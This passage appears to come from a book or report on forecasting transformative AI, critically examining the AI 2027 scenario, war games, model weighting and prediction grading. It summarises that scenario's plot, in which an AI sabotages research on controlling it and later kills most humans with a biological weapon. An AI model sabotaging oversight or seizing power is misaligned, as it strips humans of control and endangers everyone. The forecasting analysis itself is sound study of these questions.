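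Philip Tetlock found the same weakness in specialists during two decades of studying the accuracy of political experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking experts to work through scenarios about the future of countries they knew well, such as the break-up of Canada. After imagining in detail how each outcome might come about, they gave every outcome a higher probability, and the probabilities added up to well over 100%. The experts with the most flexible way of thinking, who usually forecast best, inflated their estimates the most.

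Experts who consider every outcome can at least notice that their probabilities add up to more than 100%. Suppose a forecaster assigns 40% to transformative AI by 2035, 45% to a later date this century and 50% to neither. These add up to 135%, and dividing each by 1.35 gives 30%, 33% and 37%. Someone who has read one vivid story about 2027 and none about 2070 has only one inflated estimate and no total to check it against.

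Tversky and Kahneman also warned that scenarios favour outcomes that come about through a series of likely steps over outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. Rapid AI progress makes a good story because each advance leads to the next. Delay could come from a war, a shortage of power, a fall in investment, new laws, a lack of training data or a failure of current methods. If these six events are independent and each has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is about 47%, even though a story about any one of them would seem unlikely.

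People make far fewer conjunction errors when they think in counts instead of percentages. A reader of a scenario could imagine 1,000 futures and estimate how many have transformative AI arriving by 2030, then how many of those also include the rest of the story.

### What *AI 2027* depicts and how likely its authors thought it

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025. Its first AI agents are clumsy. By early 2026, AI makes the company's software research 1.5 times as fast. In early 2027, OpenBrain nearly automates all its coding, and China steals the company's AI model. AI systems then design better AI systems, and by December they are far better than the best people at every cognitive task. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging research on how to control it. After someone leaks these signs to the *New York Times*,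 a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down.

The story has two endings. In the first, OpenBrain keeps racing, robots build factories that make more robots, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the second, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which works. The authors thought the first ending more likely, but included the second partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look too confident.

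Kokotajlo and his co-authors never gave a probability for the whole AI 2027 scenario. He told Lawfare that, of many possible futures, it seemed the most likely to the team, but that the real future would probably be quite different in many ways. Both can be true, because even the most likely of a thousand detailed futures may have less than a 1% chance of happening.

The AI 2027 team did say how likely they thought some parts of the story were. *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, reports that Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. The team kept 2027 because it was still his single most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder alone was 2030. He gave the AI's particular goals in the story a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%, and he thought it less than 50% likely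 that a hostile AI would kill all humans. A participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on AI 2027* observed that almost nobody on the project seemed to expect events to move as fast as in the story.

The most likely year can be well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, and chances of 15%, 12%, 10% and 9% for 2027, 2028, 2029 and 2030. The most likely year is 2027, but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2030. Lifland told Filan that the title probably helped to fix readers' attention on the year, more than the team had anticipated, and that some readers were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the team's median.

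### Whether the story or the model came first

Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote the *AI 2027* story and its five research supplements side by side for months. When they later tried to reconstruct the process, they concluded that some supplements had influenced the story much more than others. Many readers had assumed that they calculated the forecasts first and then wrote the story to illustrate them.

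| Supplement | Influence on the story |
|---|---|
| Computing power | Its numbers went straight into the story, starting with a first version in early 2024 |
| Goals of the AI | Early versions led the authors to choose the goals that the AI has |
| Security | It supported the theft of the model and affected details of the cyberattacks |
| Speed of progress after automated coding | It affected the choice of milestones and how fast research goes at each one |
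| Date of automated coding | It served mostly as a check on a year the authors had already chosen |

The year 2027 came from Kokotajlo's median forecast in early 2024. He thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks, and that companies mainly had to train it to do those. He had also made a crude version of what later became one of the project's two timeline models. Kokotajlo says the team would have rewritten the story if the finished model had convinced them 2027 was implausible.

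Checking the story's date against a timelines model supports the date only if the check could have failed. It could have, but a model with a median in the 2030s might still have passed if it gave 2027 a reasonable chance. When the work pointed to a somewhat later date, the team left the story as it was, because moving it by a year would have taken a lot of time and, they thought, would not have changed the implications. The team estimated that the timelines model took about 5% as much effort as the story. A later correction moved the model's median by more than two years. This undermined the check but not the main basis for the date in the title, which was one person's judgement.

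### Fiction, graphs and war games

Marcus called *AI 2027* a work of fiction "crafted to look like science", with interactive graphs and numerous citations. He considered the appendix on superhuman coders thoughtful, but its argument is only that such coders could exist by 2027, and just one of its three forecasts gave this even odds. The plot depends on much more, including machines that have drives of their own and choose to turn against people. Marcus also noticed that the scenario tends to skip the explanations an engineer would want. For instance, it introduces one new AI system through a briefing for the president rather than by explaining how anyone built it.

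titotal made a similar objection after reading the code. *AI 2027* stood out from other short stories about AI because its authors presented it as a forecast based on rigorous modelling, and titotal suspected that this combination was what made it spread. Few readers would check 300 lines of code, but many would see the graphs and trust the plot more. Inference Magazine's *AI 2027* recommends reading the work in both ways, as a forecast and as speculative fiction that grew out of the culture of the AI laboratories.

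In an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, Kokotajlo responded to the charge that the scenario was science fiction. He said that most fiction sets out to entertain or to prove a point, while he and his colleagues were trying to guess what would really happen. That describes their aim fairly, but readers can respond only to the text. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the scenario several times to make it more engaging. If imagining an event makes it seem more likely, as in Carroll's experiment, then livelier prose will make a forecast date more convincing without adding evidence for it.

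*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* compares the forecasters' project to war games about an invasion of Taiwan. Such games help armies prepare, even though nobody expects them to match a future war precisely. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly argues that games cannot predict the future but make trade-offs visible and help people study unlikely disasters.

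This argument supports writing scenarios but gives little support for the date. A war game about Taiwan starts with an invasion, or with a crisis that could lead to one, so the players learn what might follow but not whether China will invade in 2028 or 2040.

AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes the organisation's own game, which eight to fourteen people play for four hours. It starts in April 2027 of the project's story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The project has run the game more than 30 times, with AI researchers, congressional staff and journalists among the players. Most games end with superintelligence, and a few with a third world war. Because the organisers choose the starting date, the games provide no evidence for it, however many are played. They chose that date because they consider it the last point in their story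 that comes close to a robust prediction.

War games have sometimes predicted real events. A talk published by the Hoover Institution describes the Sigma games that American officials played in 1964. The players answered each move with a slightly stronger one, and the games pointed to a long and expensive war in Vietnam. But people remember the Sigma games because they turned out to be right, so their success is weak evidence that war games in general are reliable.

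### An old story and a rival one

Kokotajlo has written one story that is old enough to check against events. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", an imagined history of 2022 to 2026. He wrote each year on the assumption that his account of the previous years had come true. The AI Futures Project believes it held up well, and Inference Magazine called Kokotajlo "shockingly accurate".

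In his 2021 story "What 2026 Looks Like", Daniel Kokotajlo expected companies to build ever larger models that could handle images as well as text, amid enormous public excitement, and they did. He was too cautious about *Diplomacy*, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. In his story AI matches human experts at it in 2025, but by the end of 2022 Meta's program Cicero had ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league. His prediction that AI-run propaganda and censorship would divide the internet into separate political territories is much harder to score, because the answer depends on how separate the territories have to be.

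How much this record should add to Kokotajlo's credibility depends partly on how many people tried to write such histories. If 20 people had tried in 2021, and each had a 10% chance of doing this well by luck, there would have been an 88% chance that at least one succeeded, and people would now be reading that one. But very few people attempted anything so detailed, so luck is a less convincing explanation. His success is good evidence that he understood how the technology and the industry would develop over a few years, but weaker evidence about transformative AI, because his story ends before AI becomes transformative.

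titotal has also written a scenario, though explicitly not as a forecast. In "Slopworld", AI is still mediocre in 2035, but people have come to rely on it for a great deal of important work anyway, and its mistakes do the damage. The AI Futures Project had offered $2,500 for good alternatives to its own story, and the *Response* recommends "Slopworld" as a guide to the sort of future titotal expects.

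Readers can use the two stories to test how they update their forecasts. Suppose someone's forecast of transformative AI by 2030 rises from 20% to 35% after *AI 2027* and falls back to 20% after "Slopworld". Unless the stories contained new evidence of roughly equal strength, both changes probably came from how easily the reader could picture each ending. Most people have read only *AI 2027*, and Lifland was disappointed that so few good alternatives appeared.

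### What scenarios are good for

Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, establish that an outcome is feasible and help people set bounds on its probability. Writing one also forces the author to answer questions that a probability curve leaves open. For the happier ending of *AI 2027*, Lifland and his colleagues first tried to write a version in which making AI safe takes more than two or three months, but they could not find a believable way for governments to allow so long a delay. Their failed attempt showed how much the happy ending depends on the safety problem being easy, though it doesn't prove that no believable way exists.

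Questions from outsiders can expose other weak points. Filan asked why the AI in the story waits about two years after becoming superintelligent before it kills anyone. Lifland suggested that the AI wants to be certain it can survive without people, but added that the team hadn't thought much about the exact timing. Readers can't tell this from the story, because it presents dates that took months to work out in the same way as dates made up to keep the plot going.

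*AI 2027* and similar forecasts can also contain hidden assumptions. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* notes that AI forecasters seldom say how likely they think a war over Taiwan is, although Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. In one AI scenario, China doesn't blockade the island until 2034, and then only in response to American cyberattacks. Suppose a forecaster gives war a 15% chance, and gives transformative AI by 2032 a 50% chance without war and a 10% chance with it. The overall forecast should then be 44%, a small correction that the forecaster would miss without considering the possibility of war.

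People can also use scenarios to test plans. The AI Futures Project asks anyone with a policy for advanced AI to describe a concrete course of events in which it works. The project considers a plan weaker if it works only when a major government or company acts against its own interests. When one reader objected that political leaders often do this, the project replied that the plan's author should explain why they would in this case. Another reader thought many policies would fail because nobody has the authority to order a pause, inspect the computers and enforce the decision. A government can find and fix this gap in its powers now, whether a dangerous system is two years away or twenty.

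A dated story also predicts events along the way, so readers can start testing it before the ending is due. Some of these events are hard to observe. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, an *AI 2027* author admitted that the speed-up of AI research, perhaps the most important number in the story, is an educated guess, and that the team had since revised its estimate of the speed-up at the story's start. An author can make the test fairer by saying beforehand how to measure each prediction.

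Climate scientists use a more modest kind of scenario called a storyline. In 2018 Theodore Shepherd and colleagues defined it as a physically self-consistent account of how past events unfolded or how future ones plausibly could. They assign it no probability and focus on what would drive the events. For example, researchers can take a storm that once flooded a city and calculate how much rain it would bring in a warmer climate. An engineer who doesn't know when such a storm will come can still check whether the city's drains could handle the rain.

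AI forecasters could give up probabilities in the same way, but they would have less to replace them with. Climate scientists can use well-tested physics to calculate how much more water warm air can hold, while nobody has a comparable law for how much faster research goes once AI writes all the code. A storyline also describes what would happen if certain conditions held, so a writer who leaves out probabilities should probably not put a year in the title.

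### Thought experiments

Fodor objected to thought experiments as well as to science fiction. The philosopher John Norton thinks a thought experiment is an argument with picturesque details, and that it supports its conclusion only as well as the argument does. Galileo's falling stones are an example. If heavy stones fall faster than light ones, a light stone tied to a heavy one should slow it down. But the two together weigh more than the heavy one alone, so they should also fall faster than it does. The assumption leads to a contradiction, and Norton thinks we could write out the reasoning without mentioning any particular stones.

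His approach works well on a thought experiment about automated research. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of a system that is better at AI research than any human think about 50 times as fast as people. That is like having 15 million extra researchers who never sleep, and it is easy to conclude that decades of progress would take months. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. Such a system exists.
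2. The company has enough chips to run all the copies.
3. Research speeds up roughly in proportion to the amount of thinking.

The third premise is doubtful, because experiments can also limit the speed of research. None of the premises contains a date, so even if all three were true, a forecaster would still need other evidence about when such a system will exist.

The philosopher Tamar Gendler disagrees with Norton. Someone who believes that heavy stones fall faster could avoid the conclusion of the written argument, for example by denying that two stones tied together have a single natural speed. Gendler argues that picturing the stones makes such objections hard to take seriously, because it draws on practical knowledge that people have never put into words. If she is right, a thought experiment can justify a belief that its written-out premises would not.

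Her view gives some support to games like the AI Futures Project's. A former official playing the president may realise that lawyers would block a certain order, even if she could not have listed this as a premise beforehand. But such intuitions draw on experience, like the experience everyone has of handling stones, and nobody has dealt with a machine far more capable than any human. The players' reactions therefore deserve some weight in the first moves, when companies and governments are still doing familiar things, and much less once the AI is making most of the decisions.

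## Combining the evidence and testing the result

A benchmark score, a bond yield and a count of past inventions have no common unit, so a forecaster can't average them. It works better to start with a few rival models of how AI might develop. The forecaster can then use the evidence to estimate when transformative AI would arrive under each model and to decide how much to trust each one, before combining the models into one probability distribution.

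### Weighting rival models

A hypothetical forecaster has three models. In the trend model, measured progress continues, and gains on tests carry over to most work. In the bottleneck model, AI soon does most software research, but experiments, approvals and human judgement slow down everything else. In the missing-discovery model, current methods lack an ability that nobody yet knows how to add.

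| Model | Weight | Transformative AI by 2030 | By 2035 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 0.3 | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Bottleneck | 0.4 | 5% | 30% | 70% |
| Missing discovery | 0.3 | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| Combined | 1 | 14% | 34.5% | 62.5% |

Each figure in the bottom row is the average of the models' chances, weighted by the weight given to each model. For 2035, that is 0.3 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 5% = 34.5%. Averaging the models' median dates would not work, because a model that never reaches 50% has no median.

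Time horizons and compute projections help estimate the arrival date within the trend model. Studies of programmers at work help forecasters choose between the trend and bottleneck models, and comparisons with human learning affect how much weight the missing-discovery model gets. Forecasters can then check the overall probability against history. Davidson's method gave about 4.6% by 2036, so a forecaster who reaches 34.5% is claiming to have evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 11, and should be able to identify that evidence.

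Suppose that in 2027 an AI system does a vaguely defined office job for six months as well as a new employee would. The forecaster had thought this fairly likely under the trend model and unlikely under the missing-discovery model.

| Model | Weight before | Chance of the observation | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Bottleneck | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
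| Missing discovery | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The products add up to 0.33, and dividing each by that total gives the new weights. With these, the chance of transformative AI by 2035 rises from 34.5% to about 50%. If no AI system manages the job, the same calculation lowers the chance from 34.5% to 27%.

### Models nobody has thought of

This calculation assumes that one of the three models is right. A forecaster can allow for others by adding a fourth, "something else", and guessing its weight, the chance of arrival by 2035 if it is right, and the chance of the observation if it is right. If all three guesses are 20%, the forecast starts at 32% and rises to 46% after the observation.

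The "something else" model matters most when an event occurs that none of the named models expected. Suppose the event had a 2% chance under the trend model, 1% under the other two and 20% under "something else". Once it happens, the weight on "something else" should rise from 20% to 79%, and the forecaster should start looking for a better model instead of settling for the best of the old ones.

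Forecasters often make this kind of adjustment intuitively. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, used the project's model to get a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He would have reached the same numbers by giving 20% weight to scenarios the model leaves out, if the chances in those scenarios were 20% and 40%.

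Eli Lifland had done something similar in 2025. The project's model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he kept his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes he couldn't identify, and later corrections supported him. In August 2026 he again set his dates later than the model's, though by less. Three months later, METR's report on Anthropic led him and his colleagues to move their dates much earlier. Unknown factors can speed up or delay arrival, so allowing for them should usually widen the distribution in both directions.

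### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a new AI system does well on three benchmarks that come out in the same month. If the forecaster treats each result as an independent observation with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under the three original models, the forecast for 2035 rises from 34.5% to 50% after the first result, 59% after the second and 64% after the third.

Treating the two results as independent is a mistake if the benchmarks test much the same skill. The forecaster should ask how likely the second result was, given the first. A system that has passed one such test will probably pass the next under any of the three models, so the chances of a second pass might be 0.95, 0.9 and 0.85. The second result then raises the forecast only from 49.5% to 50.4%.

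Double counting is harder to see when one piece of evidence affects several parts of a model. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project explained why it now expected an automated coder sooner. It had added Claude Opus 4.6 and other new AI models to its time horizon data, and had shortened its estimate of the doubling time partly because these models continued the fast trend. Opus 4.6 had also impressed Daniel Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone makes the forecast about six months earlier. Using Opus 4.6 both to shorten the doubling time and to lower the required time horizon is legitimate only if he saw something in it that its own time horizon didn't already reflect.

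A forecast can also help create the evidence later cited for it. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the industry planned around. If investors pay for data centres because they have read that AGI is near, a forecaster who cites those data centres as independent support is partly counting the original forecast again. But the data centres are real and may bring AGI closer, so they still belong in a projection of compute.

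### Testing a forecast before its date

Forecasters need ways to test a forecast for 2035 before 2035 arrives. They can derive predictions for the next year or two, check whether the model reproduces the past, and write down beforehand what would change the forecast.

Near-term predictions are useful only where the rival models disagree. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. But someone who expects scores to rise quickly can still have a long timeline if they doubt that the scores mean much. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. A new benchmark record can't settle that kind of disagreement, but the six-month office job might.

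Backcasting, or running a model backwards from today, is a quick way to find mistakes. A backcast by titotal exposed a bug in the *AI 2027* timelines model. After the forecasters fixed it, the accelerating curve matched past time horizons much better and the plain exponential matched them worse. The *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says this was luck, since the forecasters had not tried a backcast before publishing. It also warns against relying too heavily on backcasting, because the historical trend is noisy and joins three sets of tasks with different properties. A good backcast is also weak support because a modeller who has seen the past can adjust the model until it fits. Fitting the model to data up to 2024 and then predicting 2025 is a harder test.

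Forecasters who write down in advance what would change their forecast are less likely to explain away a bad result. In comments on the April update, the AI Futures Project named some evidence that would matter: a METR trend that was obviously accelerating, a solid trend in how much AI speeds up coding, and revenue from AI coding that looked likely to overtake the combined income of all software engineers. Sarma and colleagues suggest rethinking long timelines if AI completes several-week software projects unaided or automates more than half of AI research.

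Such triggers need a definition and someone to measure them. Anthropic's figure for the share of its research that Claude led, for example, might have been very different with another definition of "led" or an outside rater. Sarma and colleagues also advise against tying automatic responses to such triggers. AI has already passed professional exams and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and none of these changed policy dramatically on its own.

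A forecast's conditions can also make it untestable. The AI Futures Project's documents had implied that its dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of its forecasters had assumed there would be none. In August 2026 the project decided to forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible. This is clearer, but if companies pause training for a few months and the predicted system arrives late, the forecasters can blame the pause. They would need to say beforehand how much a pause of a given length should delay the system.

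### Grading *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues have tested their own scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes the method in four steps:

1. Write a detailed account of how you think the future will go.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly on track and, if they are, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the story.
4. Speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match.

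In February 2026 they concluded that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The test itself partly explains the large miss on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's audit implied that a model without inside knowledge could score no more than about 84%, so the predicted 85% may have been out of reach without such knowledge. For time horizons, the forecast's accuracy depends on which prediction one uses. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the project's model that matched the story's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph that the project published by mistake.

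The overall grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. Averaging all 15 gives a pace of 75%, and their median is 84%. The project preferred to average by category, which gives 58% to 66%, because it didn't want closely related predictions about compute to dominate. This was a sensible way to treat dependent evidence. Because the forecasters graded their own scenario, it is somewhat reassuring that they preferred a method that made it look less accurate.

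The project's second grading, in August, gave 70% to 90%, but it used a different list of predictions. The forecasters had removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor one on SWE-bench Verified, and the compute predictions for late 2025. The result therefore does not show that AI had sped up.

The last step converts the pace into dates. The story was published in April 2025, and in it fully automated coding arrives 21 months after publication and superintelligence 33 months after publication. Dividing each number of months by the pace and counting from April 2025 gives the new dates.

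| Pace compared with the story | Automated coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |

The project expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow, and in February it adjusted the 65% row to mid-2028 and mid-2030. In August Kokotajlo treated the 75% row as further evidence, noted that it roughly agreed with his three other methods, and moved his forecast a month earlier because of it. But the grading relies on much the same measures as those methods, so the agreement adds little evidence.

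### What being roughly on pace confirms

AI in late 2025 was much as the story had described. Coding agents had begun to change programmers' work, while agents that order food or fill in spreadsheets struggled to find users. The forecasters admitted that some of the other predictions were easy because they were already true when the story came out.

Someone who believed in the bottleneck or missing-discovery model could have written much the same account of 2025. Suppose that year's events had a 70% chance under the trend model, 60% under the bottleneck model and 50% under the missing-discovery model. Observing them would raise the forecast for 2035 from 34.5% to only 38%. The grading is strong evidence against the view that progress would stop in 2025, but weak evidence about whether AI will take over research or stall first.

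Changing the dates in proportion also assumes that every later step will happen at the same pace. Progress in 2025 came mostly from people using larger computers, but in the story's version of 2027 it comes mostly from AI systems improving each other. The most relevant measure is therefore how much AI speeds up AI research, which is also the hardest to grade. After METR's trial with programmers, the forecasters lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was then about the same as their original estimate for the beginning, so the grade made a year of progress look like almost none. One of the scenario's authors explained in a discussion at Second Thoughts that the low grade came mostly from lowering the estimate of the starting level, not from slow growth.

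By November the assessment of this measure had reversed. Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimates for Anthropic to calculate that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The earlier grade relied largely on surveys and guesses, and the later one on estimates for a single company. Although the reversal may reflect very rapid improvement in AI over those nine months, neither grade is a firm basis for adjusting the date of superintelligence.

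Naam, an outsider who chose a different measure, reached a much less favourable result. He used data on real tasks inside OpenAI and found that, between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. He used little data from Anthropic because it had not released comparable figures. His result and the one for Anthropic can both be right, since progress may be faster at one company than at another, and faster on well-defined tasks than on ordinary work.

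Events have already differed from other parts of the story. The story put the leading American company three to nine months ahead, but by early 2026 the forecasters put the real lead at up to two months. So small a lead would make it harder for the company to slow down for a few months, as it does in the happier ending. By August the forecasters had also seen no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which it does in the story in mid-2026. One reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can yet grade the story's claims about whether AI systems share their makers' goals, although both endings depend on those claims.

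The forecasters at the AI Futures Project expected that even the data from 2026 would probably leave them unsure whether AI would begin to improve itself rapidly in 2027. They said another year of data should, on average, make them more certain. But they might become less certain if AI seemed further away, because the probability would spread over many more years.

### Whether to act on a weak model

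titotal thinks forecasts like this shouldn't guide important decisions. As a physicist, titotal expects a model to have "strong conceptual justifications or empirical validation with existing data" before anyone acts on it, and thinks the *AI 2027* timelines model had neither. titotal also fears that turning vague beliefs into yearly probabilities makes people overconfident, and therefore recommended plans robust to extreme uncertainty instead of another forecast.

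Lifland replies that people who refuse to give numbers still act on a timeline. A student who enters law school because AGI is too speculative to consider is in effect assuming that it is far away, while one who avoids all expensive commitments because the future is so uncertain is assuming that it may be close. Lifland agrees that plans should survive "extreme uncertainty", but says the phrase is too vague to guide plans by itself. It could mean that AGI is equally likely in each of the next 1,000 years, which would make the chance in the next decade 1%. It could also mean giving some weight to the dates that AI companies expect, which would make the chance much higher and strengthen the case for preparing now.

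Nobody can avoid having an implicit timeline, as Lifland says. Whether a published model improves on it depends on how close the decision is. Suppose a law degree costs a student $250,000 in fees and lost wages, and will bring in an extra $600,000, or nothing if AGI arrives first. The degree is worth taking if the chance of AGI arriving first is below about 58%. A student who thinks the chance is 10% and one who thinks it is 40% should both enrol, so neither needs a better model to decide.

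Corrections to the *AI 2027* model cut its estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from 55% to 30%. Anyone who would have acted at 10%, such as an official deciding whether to hire a few experts, still had good reason to act. But someone who had decided to leave a career if the chance passed 40% would have left because of errors that the forecasters later corrected. titotal's warning therefore applies most strongly to major, irreversible choices that depend on the exact probability.

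Robust plans are not always available either. Someone who wants to influence AI policy within three years might take a job with a state legislator now, while someone with 30 years might first earn a doctorate. Doing half of each could work badly in both cases. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz sets a more modest standard. He rejects both plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that assume everything will happen in 2027 and have no fallback.

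### Broad timelines and preparation

In 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that most people should adopt a broad timeline instead of choosing between short and long ones. He defines transformative AI roughly as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

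Ord gives two main reasons. The first is that well-informed people from different fields disagree, and anyone with a narrow range of dates has to assume that almost all the others are mistaken. The second is that many of those people have broad distributions themselves. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything was 2028, but he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it was more than 25 years away. Ord thought a policymaker who heard "four years" would badly misunderstand this forecast, and that "no idea when it will happen" would be a better summary, though it leaves out some of what Kokotajlo knows.

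The large change in Kokotajlo's own dates that November supports Ord's warning against settling on one date. Ord's argument from disagreement is less decisive. Experts who rely on the same few measurements may all make the same error, and then even the full range of their views would be too narrow. And a forecaster with good evidence that others lack should use it. A broad distribution is a sensible starting point, but without near-term tests it can become impossible to prove wrong.

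Ord denies that uncertainty lets people pick whichever date they like. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as though it won't, even though it probably won't. He thinks governments should do more to prepare for early arrival, because the world is least ready for it. But he worries that people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting slower projects. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book begun now would probably still be in time.

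Sarma and colleagues also want governments to plan for a range of dates. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and the RAND study recommends treating early AGI the same way, as a contingency that is plausible, serious and hard to prepare for. Planners still need at least rough probabilities, because a ministry that can prepare for only three of ten contingencies has to judge which are more likely as well as which would do more harm.

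Some preparations, such as training government staff to test AI systems, are worth making almost regardless of when AGI arrives. Others make sense only on a particular timeline. Strict emergency rules for AI companies could prevent a disaster if AGI is two years away, but if it is thirty years away they might mainly protect large companies from smaller rivals. Sarma and colleagues warn that "better safe than sorry" can justify almost any precaution if nobody counts such harms.

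They also recommend different signals for different policies. Security measures should begin as soon as an AI system shows a dangerous ability, because waiting until the system is widely used would be too late. Help for workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages, but governments need years to pass the laws and build the systems that deliver it. A government that waits for layoffs before designing unemployment insurance is implicitly assuming that change will be slow.
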